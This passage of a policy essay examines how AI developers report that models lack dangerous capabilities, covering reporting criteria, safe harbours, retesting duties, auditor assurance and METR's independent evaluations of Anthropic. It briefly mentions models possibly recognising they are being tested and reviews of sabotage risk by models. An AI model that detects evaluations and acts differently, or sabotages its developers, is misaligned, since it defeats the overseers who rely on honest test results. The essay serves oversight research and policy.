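McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

Two of the criteria would change absence claims considerably. One requires the developer to name, for each important test, the score that would rule the capability out, if there is one, and to disclose whether it chose that score before running the test. The other requires it to describe the evidence that would have changed its overall conclusion and, for full marks, to disclose whether it registered that description in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 fell below CB-2 lacked this information.

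In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues set a threshold of 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, the score that science undergraduates achieve. Because the questions are much easier than real laboratory work, a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability.

STREAM has no criterion for a test's sensitivity or for an expiry date. It also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for an honest account of a bad test. It rewards precision mainly by making a bounded claim less work to prepare. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of the criteria.

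Any prescribed format invites boilerplate. Courts and regulators have been more willing to accept long, standardised risk warnings from public companies, so a developer might expect the same treatment for a long, standardised system card. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent boilerplate by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. They also had five people score two reports using a near-final version of the criteria, which they then clarified. A developer can still reuse last year's paragraphs, but reusing last year's number of attempts or confidence interval would be a false statement that anyone checking its logs would find.

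A more serious worry is that details may help attackers. The invented claim wouldn't help anyone break into a network, but if a biology report named the step at which a model fails, a criminal could learn from it where to look for other help. STREAM lets developers withhold such details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

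Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to adopt a reproducibility standard that goes further by tying the strength of a claim to who has seen the evidence. If the evidence is public, authors can make the claim in full. If only a confidential panel has reviewed it, they can make a strong but qualified claim. If no outsider can see it, they may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

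They illustrate the middle case with an invented model that stayed below a threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons of mass destruction. The panel accepts the claim within its stated scope and publishes three caveats. The automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, the testers didn't give the model tools for working as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognised the test.

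The proposal covers conference papers, but developers don't need a conference's permission to publish a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research, but it doesn't seem to affect their system cards. The panel would also start with at most five papers per conference cycle, each taking 40 to 60 hours of work.

A regulator could apply the same principle to releases. A developer that couldn't support a bounded claim that its model lacks a capability would have to apply the safeguards for that capability, as OpenAI did voluntarily with GPT-5. Hedging would then no longer allow lighter safeguards or an earlier release. The rule would be expensive for developers whose evidence is mixed, and some would pay for safeguards that their models don't need. But they could avoid the expense by testing better, rather than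 by writing vaguely as they can today.

### A safe harbour for specific claims

SB 53's good-faith exception works like a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. But it protects reasonable hedges and reasonable bounded claims equally, so it gives developers no reason to prefer bounded claims.

A safe harbour that rewarded precision would cover only claims that include every part listed in the first table. The developer would also have to keep its logs, report near misses and withdraw the claim when it expired. In the running example, this protection raises the value of the bounded claim from 7.3 to 8.5, above both alternatives.

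Such a safe harbour could easily shield poor tests. Suppose it protected every well-documented claim, however weak the test, and readers didn't discount the weak ones. A developer with the 20% test would get a null result 94% of the time and expect about 8.0 from its claims. With the 85% test, it would get a null result less often and expect only 6.3. The safe harbour would then reward developers for testing less, as a rule that punishes only deliberate lies does.

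Requiring a minimum sensitivity of, say, 80% would remove this advantage, but only if someone other than the developer planted the abilities that its testers had to find, since developers would otherwise plant ones that are easy to find.

The protection should also cover only the statement itself. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's network, the hospital should still be able to sue the developer for releasing the model carelessly. But lawmakers could stop the hospital from using the developer's published account of what it had not tested as proof of carelessness, much as courts exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident. The hospital could still get the test logs, and developers would have less reason to omit testing gaps from their claims.

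### Retesting and correcting

McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single improvements in elicitation, such as training a model to use tools, raised test scores enough to rival those of much larger models. They want developers to forecast how much performance might rise with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for a model that anyone can download. Those forecasts would be a sensible basis for setting expiry dates for absence claims.

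Lawmakers could also require developers to retest their models and publish the results when a claim expired or a new technique met the claim's conditions for retesting. If this duty applied only to developers that made bounded claims, it would encourage hedging, since a developer that wrote "we found no evidence" would have nothing to renew. Lawmakers would therefore have to apply it to every model above a certain size, whatever its developer had written.

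Developers would also need a reason to retest thoroughly. In the running example, suppose a retest raises the chance of discovery from 50% to 80%. The expected penalty for the bounded claim then rises from 1.2 to 1.9. If developers that corrected themselves promptly paid 10 instead of 40, the expected penalty would fall to about 0.5, and the retest would be worth doing.

A correction is more useful when readers can see what changed. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix described the differences between the two reviews.

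Retesting every old model would be a heavy burden on companies that release new ones every few months. The duty to retest could end when a developer withdraws a model, which also ends most of the risk. The duty would have to last longer for downloadable models, because the developer can't recall copies people already have.

### Liability for the testing instead of the result

Courts could judge how a developer tested, regardless of whether the capability later surfaced. This is the reasonableness rule, one of the three liability rules compared earlier, and it protects an honest developer from bad luck. On its own, though, it wouldn't favour bounded claims. A developer that had tested well would face no penalty for any wording, so it would choose the flat claim and collect the full 10.

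The rule therefore also needs to require that the wording not go beyond the evidence, as the FTC already expects of advertisers. A flat claim would break this requirement because no current test can support it, and a regulator could see that by comparing the claim with the test report, without waiting for an attack. A hedge would not protect a careless developer, because the testing standard would apply whatever the developer wrote. For a developer that had tested properly, the bounded claim would be worth 8.5 and the hedge 8.

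Under this rule, a false claim may go unpunished, which seems unfair to people who relied on it, but they could still sue for the harm itself, as under the safe harbour. The rule also works only as long as the testing standard stays demanding. A law that requires a measured sensitivity should stay demanding for longer than one that names a particular test, because an outsider can plant new abilities in newer models each year and check whether the developer's methods still find them.

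### What auditors mean by "nothing has come to our attention"

Accountants have long had to draw conclusions from searches that found nothing, and they distinguish two levels of assurance. In a full audit of a company's accounts, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a serious undetected error unlikely, then gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. This is called reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

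A review of half-year accounts usually involves much less work than an audit, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit. The accountant then gives limited assurance, typically by writing that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the accounts are materially wrong.

An accountant's statement that "nothing has come to our attention" sounds like a developer's hedge, but the accountant has to do more to justify it. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts, requires the accountant to summarize the work behind the conclusion and to investigate further if they notice something suspicious. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of search found nothing, whereas a developer can say "we found no evidence" after a thousand hours of testing or an afternoon.

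Reasonable and limited assurance suit different parts of a bounded claim. An auditor with access to the logs could give reasonable assurance that the developer made 300 attempts, removed the refusals and left out no successes. No one could honestly give more than limited assurance that the model lacks the capability, because no established test provides an upper limit on what a model can do. An AI auditor should write the two conclusions separately, since readers might otherwise mistake confidence in the records for confidence that the model lacks the capability.

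Auditors can only check definite claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because companies "are not in the business of making structured, standardized claims" about risk. She is writing mainly about loss of control, where methods are least settled, but her point is also a reason to expect audits to favour bounded claims. An auditor examining a hedged claim could confirm little more than that the developer's files contained no contrary evidence.

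Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. When the factories chose and paid them, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

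AI regulators could copy all three measures. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose some similar measures for their panel, including a ban on academics who received money from a leading AI company in the previous two years. Finding enough eligible people may be difficult because many people who know how to test advanced models have worked with the companies that make them.

### Evaluators who can publish without permission

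An outside evaluator can do little about a misleading claim if the developer controls what the evaluator publishes. Under earlier arrangements, for example, companies could review and approve some of METR's evaluation reports. The companies had no right to approve publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot behind the report to provide robust accountability.

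Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

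This arrangement discourages hedges as well as false claims. An evaluator that has seen the test results can tell the public when a developer has made a vague statement in place of a precise, unfavourable one, so the developer gains less from being vague. A developer with good evidence benefits because its bounded claim is more believable when an outsider is free to disagree.

Three weeks after the announcement, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

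Anthropic had broader powers over the accompanying assessment than the October terms suggest. It could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of METR's best evidence. METR could at least disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's case on sabotage by its models, METR had also obtained nonpublic evidence, some in writing and some in conversation. Both times, readers had to trust METR about evidence they couldn't see.

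Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

The November review suggests that these ties don't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic, but they could affect how strongly it does so. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A voluntary standard can't stop a company from ending an evaluator's access after a bad review, but a law could do so by giving approved evaluators a right of access and a right to publish, with a regulator instead of the developer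 deciding which redactions are necessary.
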